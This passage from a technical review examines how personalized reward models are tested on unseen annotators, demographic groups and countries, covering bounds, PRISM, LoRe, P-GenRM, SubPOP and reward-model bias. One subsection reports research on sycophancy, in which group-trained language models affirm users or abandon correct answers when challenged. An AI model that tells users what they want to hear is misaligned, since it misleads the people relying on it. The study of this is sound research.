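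The formula holds for a single model fixed before anyone looks at the data, so researchers can use it to plan a test of a finished model on held-out data. It doesn't cover training, which searches through many models and keeps the one that does best on the sample, partly by luck. For that case Barreto and colleagues derive a second bound in which 2N/δ replaces 2/δ, where N is roughly the number of distinguishable models that training could have produced. If N is a million, g rises from 3.7 to 17.5. An adaptive model has a larger N than a pooled one, so it may need more data to do equally well if everyone wants the same thing, and it has an advantage only if people disagree.

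For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest with one judgement per person. But nobody could build an adaptive model from such data, because one choice per person can't show which preferences go together. The bound also assumes that annotators are a random sample of the target population, so even a well-designed test on a thousand English speakers gives no guarantee about people who don't speak English.

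### When the model knows nothing about the person

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) tested a reward model on PRISM without examples. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on 21,474 preference pairs from 1,113 participants. It was right on 64.00% of 5,402 pairs from 278 other participants, about three points better than a model from the same family with half a billion parameters.

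There were about 19 test pairs per person. If the model's accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the ordinary margin of error on the 64.00% is about 1.7 points, and the bound above gives 2.9. The comparison between the two models is more precise, because both were tested on the same people and pairs.

The score is evidence that PRISM's participants share some preferences and that the model has learned part of them. It isn't evidence that the model captures how participants differ, because the model is pooled. It also doesn't show why people made their shared choices, because a cue that correlates with most people's choices also predicts new people's choices, as the length reward did in the toy case.

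The small model's result makes this harder to dismiss. That model already scored about 11 points above chance, and one fourteen times as large scored only three points higher, so most of the score must come from something fairly easy to detect. That could be a cue such as length, or something people really want, such as an answer that addresses the question. Most of the issues in the test were also not new to the model, because Raj held out participants but not topics.

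An average also doesn't show how errors are spread across people. A score of 64% could mean that the model is right 64% of the time for everyone, or 70% of the time for four people in five and 40% for the fifth, which is worse than guessing at random. Calculated from errors, B is zero in the first case and 0.014 in the second, so publishing it alongside the average would be useful.

Most of *PEBS* concerns something else, the different ways in which people use a rating scale. One participant gives a good answer 95 out of 100 and another gives it 70. Raj fits a line for each rater that converts the model's reward into that rater's scores, and pulls the line towards the average one when there are few ratings to go on. For raters who had already supplied some ratings, this cut the root-mean-square error of the predicted scores by 8.58%, from 25.52 to 23.33 points. Pairwise accuracy stayed at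 68.34%. Stretching or shifting someone's scale doesn't change which of two responses comes out higher, so a model can get better at predicting people's ratings without getting any better at predicting their choices. (Most of these raters had also supplied training pairs for the reward model, which may be why 68.34% is higher than the score on new people.)

An older study shows what can happen when a model that has learned about some people is tested on others. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained language models to predict how particular annotators would label a text, for example as hateful or funny. As well as the text, the models could use two embeddings, which are lists of numbers adjusted during training. One represents the annotator, and the other averages over the labels the annotator gave to other texts. The table compares a text-only model with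 the best of three versions that use one or both embeddings.

| Task | Known annotators: text only | Known annotators: with embeddings | New annotators: text only | New annotators: with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 75.1% | 76.7% | 74.9% | 74.2% |
| Emotion | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Humour | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Whether a text implies a claim | 40.8% | 44.4% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
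| Sentiment | 47.1% | 64.6% | 43.9% | 40.8% |

The embeddings improved results on every task when the annotators were the same in training and testing. With new annotators, they made no difference on one task and made results slightly or moderately worse on the others. The largest gain, 17.5 points on sentiment, became a loss of 3.1 points. This is unsurprising, because a new annotator has no trained embedding. But a researcher who tested only on known annotators would have concluded that the model handles disagreement well, when it had learned only to handle those particular people.

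### Fitting a few weights to a new person

To do better, a model needs something that carries over from the annotators to a stranger. Barreto and colleagues propose what they call reward features. A network turns each response a to a prompt x into a list of d numbers, the features φ₁ to φ_d, which are the same for everyone. Each person h has a weight for each feature, and the person's reward is the weighted sum

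$$r_h(x,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,a).$$

Suppose there are two features, detail and warmth, and response A has the values 2 and 0 while response B has 1 and 2. A person with weights of 1 for detail and 0.2 for warmth gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1.4, so under the Bradley–Terry formula they choose A with probability 65%. A person with the weights swapped gives A 0.4 and B 2.2, and chooses A with probability 14%. In practice, the network learns unnamed features from preference pairs that carry an anonymous ID for each annotator.

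Testing on a new person then takes three steps:

1. Train the network and all the annotators' weights together.
2. Freeze the network and fit only the new person's weights, using a few of that person's choices. This is ordinary logistic regression, a standard problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.
3. Score the model on the person's remaining choices.

The design can describe a new person only as a new mixture of things that mattered to the training annotators. If none of them cared whether an answer quotes scripture, nothing in training would push the network to learn a feature for it, and no set of weights could reflect the preference of a new person who does care.

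Barreto and colleagues used synthetic users as annotators in their main experiments. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and assigned each user a like or dislike for each property. After ten examples from each of 500 held-out users, a model with 32 learned features correctly predicted about 70% of their choices.

Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary pooled model to the same ten examples did no better than leaving the model unchanged. A model trained without annotator IDs apparently doesn't learn the features on which people differ, and a handful of examples can't add them afterwards. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, general-purpose language models from 2024, did no better than chance with the ten examples in their prompts.

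*LoRe* uses almost the same design. Its shared part computes several basic rewards for each response from the internal representation of an existing reward model. A new person's reward is a weighted average of these, with no negative weights. The table compares it with a pooled model trained on the same representation. The "unseen" people did supply some examples for fitting their weights.

| Data | Unseen people | Examples from each | Pooled: seen | Pooled: unseen | LoRe: seen | LoRe: unseen |
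|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.3% | 86.4% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.2% | 93.1% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 training pairs per seen person | 20 real | 50 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 training pairs per seen person | 20 real | 50 | 63.2% | 64.3% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
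| PRISM | 643 real | about 4 | 64.0% | 61.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

The PRISM row is the most informative because it has many real people. On seen people, LoRe and PAL, an earlier adaptive method, scored almost the same, at 71.0% and 70.8%. The difference appeared only on unseen people, where LoRe again scored 71.0% and PAL scored 59.0%.

Ten points is a large lead over the pooled model for four examples per person, and some of it may not come from personalization. LoRe combines several basic rewards where the pooled model has one, so it might fit the data better even if everyone had the same weights. The examples also come from the person's own conversations, and people return to the same subjects, so a fit to those subjects could be mistaken for a fit to the person. *Reward Basis Decomposition* swaps in somebody else's personal model, and the same comparison would help here. If accuracy stayed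 near 71% after the swap, little of the lead would come from differences between individuals.

The Reddit rows, in which workers chose between two summaries of a post, are another reason for caution. With 100 training pairs per seen person, LoRe is 6.2 points ahead of the pooled model on unseen people. With 150 pairs the lead is 2.4 points, almost entirely because the pooled model improved, so part of the original lead came from the pooled model having too little data. These rows also include only 20 unseen people, which is few by the reasoning behind the bound, regardless of how many pairs each person judged.

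### Reward models standing in for people

The highest scores in the table come from simulated users. PersonalLLM is a dataset in which ten existing reward models score eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts. *LoRe* defines each simulated user as a weighted mixture of those ten scores.

In the "very diverse" setting, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one of ten reward models, so the 1,000 seen users include about 100 near-copies of each model, and so do the 1,000 unseen users. Each unseen user therefore closely matches about 100 users in the training data. The test measures whether nine examples are enough to tell which of ten known types a user belongs to, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure generalization to unfamiliar preferences. The set-up also favours LoRe in two other ways. The simulated users are weighted averages of a few rewards, exactly as the method assumes,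 and every pair consists of a user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so there are no close calls.

Barreto and colleagues also used reward models as users, but held out a whole reward model in each round. They trained on the others, then adapted to the held-out one with 50 examples. They used eight reward models in one experiment and ten in another, and kept only the cases where at least three disagreed with the majority. Their adaptive model matched or beat the pooled model in most rounds.

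This is a harder test because training includes no copy of the held-out user. But there are only eight or ten users, and each is a model that averages over many people. Barreto and colleagues conjecture that adapting would help more with the real individuals, whose differences the averaging has smoothed out.

That may be right, but real people are also less consistent than reward models, which makes adapting to them harder. Suppose new users come in two types who disagree on every question used for adaptation. A reward model always answers the same way, so one answer identifies its type. If a person answers in line with their type 80% of the time, one answer identifies the type correctly 80% of the time, and the majority of five answers does so 94% of the time. At 60% consistency, the majority of five is right only 68% of the time. Adaptation from four or ten examples should therefore look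 easier with simulated users than it is with people.

### Borrowing from similar users

Weights on unnamed features are hard to inspect. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write out its reasoning instead. The model drafts a description of a person from their earlier choices, derives weighted criteria for the current question, and scores both responses against those criteria. To help with people who have little history, *P-GenRM* sorts users into 50 clusters, called prototypes, and averages the score based on the person's own history with scores based on the histories of similar users in the same cluster.

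They tested the model on part of PRISM, filtered for questions on which personal preferences should matter.

| Method, eight-billion-parameter model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three earlier adaptive methods | 56.7% to 58.3% |
| Pooled reward model, fine-tuned on the unfiltered data | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one set of criteria | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 32 sets of criteria from the person's own history | 67.7% |
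| P-GenRM, 16 sets from the person's own history and 8 similar users | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 57.7% |

The pooled model beat all three earlier adaptive methods by at least five points, so adapting to a person can do more harm than good. P-GenRM beat the pooled model, but by only two points before the extra sampling. Similar users contributed little: combining eight of them with 16 sets of the person's own criteria worked about as well as drawing 32 sets of the person's own criteria, and relying on similar users alone was worse than ignoring the person altogether. People with similar histories evidently still differ on many of the questions in this test.

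To test P-GenRM on new users with sparse histories, the researchers used LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs each question with the asker's past questions and criteria for what they wanted from an answer. Because the dataset contains no choices between responses, six language models wrote answers and three others ranked them by how well they met each person's criteria. P-GenRM's average rank correlation with this ranking was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a general-purpose model almost thirty times its size.

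That lead of 0.019 is very small. Each reported correlation is a value that can come from comparing just two rankings of six items, which suggests that the test used one ranking for each of the three subject areas. If so, 0.019 is the smallest lead the test could measure. Language models also supplied the answers counted as correct, so even a large lead would show only that P-GenRM's predictions of what people would like match those of the language models.

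### What a few choices leave out

A recorded choice shows which response a person preferred but not by how much. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that this limits how well a model can adapt. They studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer can adapt to a new person "in context" by reading that person's choices as part of its input, without further training.

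They compared two groups of simulated newcomers, one with preferences from the same distribution as the training population and one with preferences from a different distribution. Accuracy fell from 93.6% on the familiar preferences to 78.3% on the unfamiliar ones for a simplified one-layer transformer, and from 92.5% to 69.4% for GPT-2, a small language model. With binary choices alone, then, the models transferred poorly. Nearly all the tests above would have missed this because they draw their new people from the same population as the training annotators.

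The one-layer model's error can provably remain however much data the model gets. The model averages the person's choices and multiplies the result by numbers fixed in training, but the average does not grow in proportion to the strength of a preference. Suppose there is only one feature, the two responses always differ by 1 on it, and a choice counts as +1 if the person picks the response with more of it and −1 otherwise. A person whose weight on the feature is 1 has an average choice of 0.46, and a person whose weight is 4 has an average of 0.96. A multiplier that correctly turns 0.46 into 1 turns 0.96 into 2.1 instead of 4. With several features, these errors can distort the features' relative importance and so change which response the model predicts the person will choose.

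The paper calls adaptation from binary choices "fundamentally impossible", but its proof supports only a narrower claim. The logistic regression in LoRe and in reward features can still infer the strength of a preference from how consistently a person chooses, if there are enough choices and the Bradley–Terry formula holds. The GPT-2 results suggest that the difficulty with binary choices extends beyond the one-layer model, but they don't establish that larger or differently trained networks would share it.

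Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to choose. In a standard psychological model of decisions, people choose faster when they have a stronger preference, and the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the difference in rewards. Adding response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar preferences to 89.1% for the one-layer model and 87.5% for GPT-2.

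They repeated the comparison on real choices between pairs of foods by 42 people, holding out a small group and giving GPT-2 sixteen example choices. Without response times, it scored 67.5% on familiar people and 63.1% on the held-out group, a drop of 4.4 points compared with 23 in the simulation. With response times, it scored 71.0% and 70.5%. But the held-out people weren't really unknown to the model. Everyone had first rated all the foods, and the model received those ratings as input, so it only had to learn how people weigh one food against another. Response times may also be less useful for chatbot answers, where they depend heavily on how much there is to read.

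### How much of a personalized score is personal

A reward model can score well on a new person's choices without any information about that person, so a high score alone isn't evidence that it has learned that person's preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* tests this with a control. The benchmark has 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each with its asker's own criteria. For each question, a language model wrote one response that follows the criteria, which counts as the correct choice, and another that avoids them. The researchers then ran existing reward models on the pairs without any information about the user. If the pairs differed only in personal ways, the models should have scored about 50%. The weakest scored close to that, but the better ones reached about 70% to 75%.

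None of that can come from knowledge of the individual. The researchers attribute it to overlap between what a person asked for and what nearly anybody would want. For example, one user's criteria include communication with a supervisor. The correct response encourages an open conversation, while the other focuses on technical detail. Most people would prefer the first response, regardless of who had asked. If general preferences like this one settled half of the pairs and a model guessed on the rest, it would score 75%.

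The researchers' data support this explanation. Their human raters gave the correct responses 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, depending on the subject area, and the incorrect ones 4.30 to 4.55, so a general preference for helpful answers already favours the correct response. Simple classifiers that use only stylistic features, such as sentence length and the frequency of function words, reach 61% to 65% accuracy after training on part of the benchmark. However, paraphrasing all the responses changed the reward models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points, so the models don't seem to depend on exact phrasing.

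An adaptive model that scores 75% on such a benchmark may therefore have learned nothing about individual people. The important measure is how much the score rises when the model receives information about the person whose preferences it is predicting. The researchers made this comparison with GPO, a method originally designed to predict group preferences. One version received only the question and the responses, and the other also received a summary of the user's history.

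| Base model | Subject area | Without the user's history | With it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Arts | 63.9% | 63.1% | −0.8 |
| | Lifestyle | 65.1% | 67.4% | +2.3 |
| | Society | 63.0% | 67.7% | +4.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Arts | 58.8% | 60.6% | +1.8 |
| | Lifestyle | 66.5% | 66.6% | +0.1 |
| | Society | 67.6% | 68.5% | +0.9 |

Even in the most favourable row, the user's history added fewer than five points to the model's score, which was 13 points above chance with no information about the user. The language model that was given the written criteria scored nearly perfectly, so there is plenty of room for improvement, but these models gain little from a person's past questions.

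The same subtraction is useful wherever a paper reports a personalized score. P-GenRM scores 65.3% on PRISM, which is 15.3 points above chance, but the pooled model in the same table is already 13.3 points above chance. Even the remaining two points may not all come from personalization, because the two models differ in design as well as in the user information they receive.

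## Testing on demographic groups left out of training

An adaptive model can predict a new person's preferences from a label in the prompt, such as "aged 65 or over", instead of from that person's earlier choices. To test this on a held-out group, researchers remove every training example that carries the group's label, then have the model predict that group's answers. The model must infer what the label implies from the labels it trained on and from what the underlying language model had already learned about that group from ordinary text.

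Predicting the preferences of a held-out group is harder in one way than predicting those of held-out individuals, because everyone in the group may differ from the rest of the population in the same direction, while a randomly chosen stranger usually resembles somebody in the training data. It is easier in another way, because the group's members often stay in the training data under other labels. For example, if researchers remove only the age label, a 70-year-old Protestant woman in Texas still contributes to the training figures for women, Southerners and Protestants.

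### Predicting polls for unfamiliar groups

Suh and colleagues ran this kind of test with their SubPOP dataset. Its training set has 3,229 questions from 53 surveys of Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and records how 22 groups answered each question. Each group is defined by one attribute (region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion), so there are figures for women and for Hindus but not for Hindu women.

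Training on the whole distribution of answers, with the Kullback–Leibler loss, makes a model's predictions much more accurate than training on only the most popular answer in each group. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023, both ways, its average Wasserstein distance from the real answers in OpinionQA was 0.106 with full distributions and 0.163 with only the most popular answers.

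They tested four models on OpinionQA, whose surveys they had kept out of training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs with its own respondents and methods. In the table, "Before" means the model only received the group's name in its prompt.

| Average distance from real answers | OpinionQA: before | OpinionQA: after | General Social Survey: before | General Social Survey: after |
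|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| *Even guess* | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| *Human sampling floor* | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

For the sampling floor, Suh and colleagues redrew each group's respondents 1,000 times, keeping each person's answers together.

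They put the improvement over the best baseline at 32% to 46% on OpinionQA and 39% to 42% on the General Social Survey. The averages in the table support the General Social Survey range but give 32% to 40% for OpinionQA. But for Mistral-7B on the General Social Survey, a prompt with five worked examples reached 0.175, which makes that improvement 34%. With either set of figures, almost all of the gain carried over to the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

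Suh and colleagues also fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which had already been through RLHF. It did almost as well as the ordinary version on OpinionQA (0.109 against 0.106) but clearly worse on the General Social Survey (0.148 against 0.121). A test that used only Pew's questions, as OpinionQA does, would not have shown this gap.

Some OpinionQA topics were also new. No training survey was mainly about guns, although Pew's general politics surveys may have included a few questions about them. On OpinionQA's gun survey, the distance fell by 24% to 30% for the three smaller models. Training did include a survey on a topic similar to privacy, Americans and their data, yet two of those three models improved by only 8% and 9% on privacy. Having a similar topic in training evidently did not reliably predict how much a model would improve.

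For the held-out groups, Suh and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and 23 groups that had no label in the training data. Their measure is the share of the gap to the sampling floor that training closes:

$$\frac{d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}}}{d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{floor}}}$$

| Held-out group | Floor | Before | After | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.107 | 55.5% |
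| Aged 18–29 | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 54.8% |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 43.8% |
| Roman Catholic | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.098 | 37.1% |
| Orthodox Christian | 0.083 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 29.8% |
| Race "Other" | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 27.5% |

The average was 43.1% for the 23 held-out groups and 46.7% for the 22 groups in the training data, so leaving a group out lowered the average only slightly.

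Some of the held-out groups were similar to groups in training. A model could do well on "very conservative", for example, by slightly exaggerating what it learned about "conservative". Age is a better test because training included no age groups, and the four age groups still averaged 44.7%. However, the training data already reflected nearly all of these people's answers, because it included both men and women, who together make up about 99% of respondents. Nearly everyone over 65, for example, contributed to the figures for one of those two groups.

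The results for small groups are probably worse than they look. Subtracting the floor assumes that the total error is the sum of sampling error and the model's own error. If the two are independent, the total is closer to the square root of the sum of their squares. Calculated this way, the share for people aged 65 or over drops only from 44% to 41%, but the share for Orthodox Christians drops from 30% to 22%.

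More data of the same kind would improve results only slowly, because a quarter of the training set already gave 72% to 78% of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, to reach a distance of 0.07.

### Does the group's name matter?

A model can get closer to every group's answers without learning how the groups differ. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another would answer yes to a question, and an untrained model predicts 20% for both. After training, it predicts 60% for both. Its error has fallen from 50 points to 10 for the first group (an 80% reduction) and from 30 to 10 for the second (67%), although it has learned only what a typical answer looks like.

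Llama-2-7B started out barely better than an even guess, so much of its improvement could have been of this kind. Suh and colleagues therefore ran a steering test, which checks whether predictions get worse when the prompt names the wrong group. In the example, a model that had learned both groups' answers would be exactly right when the prompt named the right group and 20 points off when it named the wrong one. The model that predicts 60% for everybody would be 10 points off either way.

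The test compares two sets of distances. The first set contains the distance between the real answers of every pair of groups, such as postgraduates and people who did not finish high school. The second set is computed the same way, except that the model's predictions replace one group's real answers in each pair. If the model uses the group label, the second set should have the same pattern as the first.

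Among the real respondents, distances grew with the difference in education. The fine-tuned model had trained on only two of the six education groups, but its predictions followed this pattern, while the original model's did not. Suh and colleagues found similar patterns for age, party and ideology, but the fine-tuned model did badly on the race category "Other". They suspect that people with such varied backgrounds are hard to predict from the answers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents.

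So the label affects the predictions in roughly the right way, even for groups left out of training. It is less clear how much of the 43.1% depends on the label, because that figure reflects both knowledge of the group and a general shift towards typical answers.

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using four language models with three to eight billion parameters. They trained a separate version of each model for each of 13 groups in the United States, using the group's most common answers to Pew questions, and tested these versions on 265 new questions. On the questions where the groups' most common answers differ, the original models picked a given group's answer 29.1% of the time. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another, the version trained on that group picked it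 40.6% of the time, and versions trained on other groups picked it 28.0% of the time. A general shift towards popular answers would have raised both of these percentages.

Naming the group in the prompt, without training, produced a difference of only two points. The models had trained on every group they were tested on, and only the questions were new. The study shows that a model can learn something specific to a group, but not that it can do so for a group left out of training.

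### What a label reveals about one person

A preference model usually has to predict one person's choices, whereas polls measure groups. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographic descriptions help predict individual judgments. They combined five datasets, totaling about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 annotators in the United States, who had judged how intimate, offensive, polite or positive a text was, or whether a conversation with a chatbot was safe. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both. They repeated each training run 30 times.

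With new texts but familiar annotators, the descriptions improved predictions on all five tasks. The ID numbers improved them much more, and adding descriptions to the ID numbers made little difference. With new annotators, none of the extra information helped noticeably. An ID number can't help with an annotator the model hasn't seen, but if the model had learned how age or education affects judgements, that knowledge should have carried over.

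Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the descriptions were working as ID numbers. Among the 261 annotators of the intimacy data, 16 were White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education or less, so his description identifies him. The gains were largest for annotators with unique descriptions, and there was no consistent gain for those with the most common ones. This is a kind of leakage, because a unique description lets the model use the same person's other ratings.

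They also mention that people with rare combinations of attributes may have unusual experiences that shape their judgements. The test on new annotators can't rule this out, since a rare combination seldom turns up again. The test was also small for some tasks, with 25 new annotators for chatbot safety and 53 each for intimacy and offensiveness. Repeating the training 30 times averages out random variation in training but not in which annotators landed in the test set, so the test could have missed a small benefit. The descriptions also left out party, ideology and religion, all of which SubPOP includes.

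A different design might make better use of demographics. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that sends each input to specialized parts of the network, chosen partly by the annotator's demographics. On a large toxicity dataset, it had a lower error than every competing model in every demographic group. But Xu and colleagues split their data by text, so 40% to 92% of annotators, depending on the dataset, appeared in both training and testing. The model also learned a representation of each annotator. Its success therefore doesn't answer the objection that descriptions work by identifying people.

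### Why group averages are easier

SubPOP and *Beyond Demographics* seem to disagree about whether labels are useful, but a label can predict a group's average well while revealing little about any one member. (Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy.)

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain this by splitting each judgement into three parts:

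$$y = c(x) + \delta(x, z) + \varepsilon$$

Here y is 1 if the annotator finds text x offensive and 0 otherwise, c is the share of the whole population that would find it offensive, δ is the adjustment for the annotator's demographic profile z, and ε is everything else about the person. A profile can help predict only c and δ. Averaging the judgements of n annotators reduces the squared error from ε to σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of ε, but doesn't remove the demographic differences.

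In the three datasets they studied, two of which Orlikowski and colleagues had also used, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same text. Even a share that small is compatible with large differences between groups. If 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of another of equal size find a post offensive, group membership explains 6.25% of the variation in individual judgements (0.125² divided by 0.25). The gap between the groups is 25 points, but a model that always guessed the majority view of a person's group would be wrong about three people in eight. If the shares were 70% and 55%, knowing a person's group would not change the model's guesses, because the majority in both groups finds the post offensive.

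Wang and colleagues trained four language models with and without demographic profiles and found the expected pattern. In a third version, the model also had to explain how the annotator's background might affect the judgement.

| Information and method | Individual judgements: balanced accuracy | Share of all annotators offended: squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.3% | 0.120 |
| Text and profile | 58.0% | 0.095 |
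| Text, profile and written reasoning | 56.5% | 0.075 |

Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on offensive and inoffensive judgements, so guessing scores 50%. Profiles made individual predictions slightly worse but clearly improved the estimate for the whole population.

However, the second column isn't good evidence that the models have learned how groups differ. The text-only model gets the same input for every annotator of a post and always gives its most likely output, so its predicted share is always 0% or 100%. If 30% of annotators are offended, predicting 0% has a squared error of 0.09. A model that answered yes for an arbitrary 20% of profiles would have a squared error of 0.01. Shuffling the profiles among a post's annotators would leave the predicted share unchanged, because the set of profiles would be the same.

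The estimates for separate groups are more informative because they depend on who has which profile. Squared error on these fell from 0.198 to about 0.18, a smaller improvement. Wang and colleagues also asked models whether a group would find a particular post more or less offensive than the population does, after allowing for the group's general tendency. Only the version that reasoned about the profile without further training did significantly better than chance, by less than four percentage points.

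The difference between averages and individuals is enough to reconcile the two sets of results, but it may not be the only explanation. SubPOP's questions are about politics and society, where party and ideology matter strongly, whereas Orlikowski and colleagues studied how people perceive texts and did not include party or ideology.

### Holding out groups in D3CODE

Wang and colleagues also ran a held-out-group test on all three levels: individuals, groups and the population. They used D3CODE, a dataset of offensiveness judgements by annotators from 21 countries, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason about annotators' profiles. From each attribute they left out one group: people from Oceania, people from Brazil, people aged 50 or over, people whose gender was listed as "Other", and people at level 8 on a scale of socio-economic status. (Two of these groups are geographical, and holding out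 countries has complications of its own.)

| Measure | Groups in training | Held-out groups |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements, balanced accuracy | 54.6% | 55.6% |
| Group's majority view, balanced accuracy | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Group's share offended, squared error | 0.255 | 0.310 |
| Population's majority view, balanced accuracy | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Population's share offended, squared error | 0.070 | 0.122 |
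| Ranking of posts by share offended, rank correlation | 0.482 | 0.368 |

Yes-or-no predictions were about as accurate for held-out groups as for familiar ones, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the model can generalize to new groups. But the model was less than five points above chance on individuals from familiar groups, so there was little room for its accuracy to fall. Accuracy would also be similar for both sets of groups if the model mostly ignored the profiles and judged the text, and the test included no text-only model for comparison.

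The squared errors and rank correlations, which depend on the predicted shares and not just the majority view, were worse for held-out groups. Some of the difference could be noise, because averages over fewer annotators vary more. With σ² at about 0.2, going from 20 annotators per post to 10 would add 0.01 to the squared error, but the population figure rose by 0.052. Unless very few annotators judged each post in the held-out groups, most of the increase must come from the model.

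This test is stricter than SubPOP's about excluding people from training, but more lenient about how much of their profile is new. Each record in D3CODE carries an annotator's whole profile, so leaving out everyone aged 50 or over should remove those people entirely. Most of a held-out person's profile labels still appear in the training data, however. For a 55-year-old woman from India, only the age group is new. The single score for all five groups also combines very different problems, because a model can place level 8 between levels 7 and 9 but has no such neighbours for "Other".

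### Whose opinions do reward models match?

Most reward models are trained on pooled preferences and never receive a demographic label, but their scores may still match some groups' opinions better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the 60 groups in OpinionQA. Elle used each model to score every possible answer to each survey question, then converted the rewards into shares by dividing each reward's exponential by the sum of the exponentials. A smaller Wasserstein distance between these shares and a group's real answers means the model matches that group better.

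Overall closeness to people's opinions depended mainly on which model was tested, but the models tended to match the same groups better. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67. The models came closest to people with incomes under $30,000, people without a college degree and Southerners. Hindus, Buddhists, Orthodox Christians, atheists and people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative were among the groups they matched worst.

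Elle considers this consistency more worrying than the overall distances, because training a chatbot depends on how a reward model ranks responses. If most reward models favour the same groups' opinions, switching to another model won't help.

At least part of the ranking has a less troubling explanation. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B did hardly better on OpinionQA than an even guess across the answer options, and its distances from the groups' answers in the SubPOP study follow much the same order. The distances were 0.221 for Orthodox Christians, 0.211 for Hindus, 0.208 for very conservative people and 0.202 for very liberal people, but only 0.149 for Southerners and 0.144 for high school graduates. Groups with strong shared opinions are far from an even guess, and polls of small religious groups contain more sampling error. Any model that predicts weak or scattered opinions will therefore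 seem to represent the same groups poorly. Ranking the groups by their distance from an even guess would show how much of the pattern remains to be explained.

Elle also tried naming the group in the prompt, in three formats. This barely changed the results, and most models matched the groups better without it. The language models in the SubPOP study also gained little from a group's name until they were trained on labelled answers. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently.

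### What else a model learns from a group's opinions

Training on a group's answers can fix a poor match, but it may also change behaviour that an opinion survey doesn't measure. Zhao and colleagues looked for changes in sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They gave their group-trained models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also asked factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. The prompts were not meant to reveal the user's group, so any difference had to come from the training.

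The versions trained with DPO matched every group's opinions better than before, but some groups gained more than others. With the same number of training examples, the accuracy gap between Democrats and Republicans roughly doubled, and the gain for women was about three times the gain for men.

Sycophancy changed in different directions. Compared with the original models, those trained on Democrats' answers affirmed forum posters more in three of the four base models, and those trained on Republicans' answers affirmed them less in all four. But the models trained on Democrats' answers were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it. Across all the trained and prompted versions, the average change was twice as large when direction was ignored as when increases and decreases could cancel out, so a single sycophancy score would hide much of the effect.

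Some of this may not be sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues took the posts on which the Democratic and Republican versions differed most and looked up the most similar training example. Both versions had trained on the same survey question, with opposite answers marked as preferred, and each model's reply supported the answer its training had marked as preferred. A model that has learned a group's views on family obligations will judge a family quarrel differently without becoming more sycophantic.

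On that reading, training on survey answers affected how the models responded in quite different conversations, as it would if they had learned a value. But Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, and other differences between the groups' answers, such as how far they were from the original model's opinions, could have produced the same changes. To help separate these explanations, they suggest dividing the respondents into groups at random and training on those groups' answers in the same way.

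## Testing on countries and regions left out of training

When researchers leave an age group out of training, most of its members stay in the data under other group labels, as they did in SubPOP. Leaving out a country removes all of its people from the data, although the underlying language model was still pretrained on text about them.

The score is harder to interpret, however, because countries differ in more than their values. If a model does worse on Kenya than on the countries it trained on, it may have failed to predict what Kenyans value, or some other difference between the countries may have lowered its score.

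### What else changes at a border

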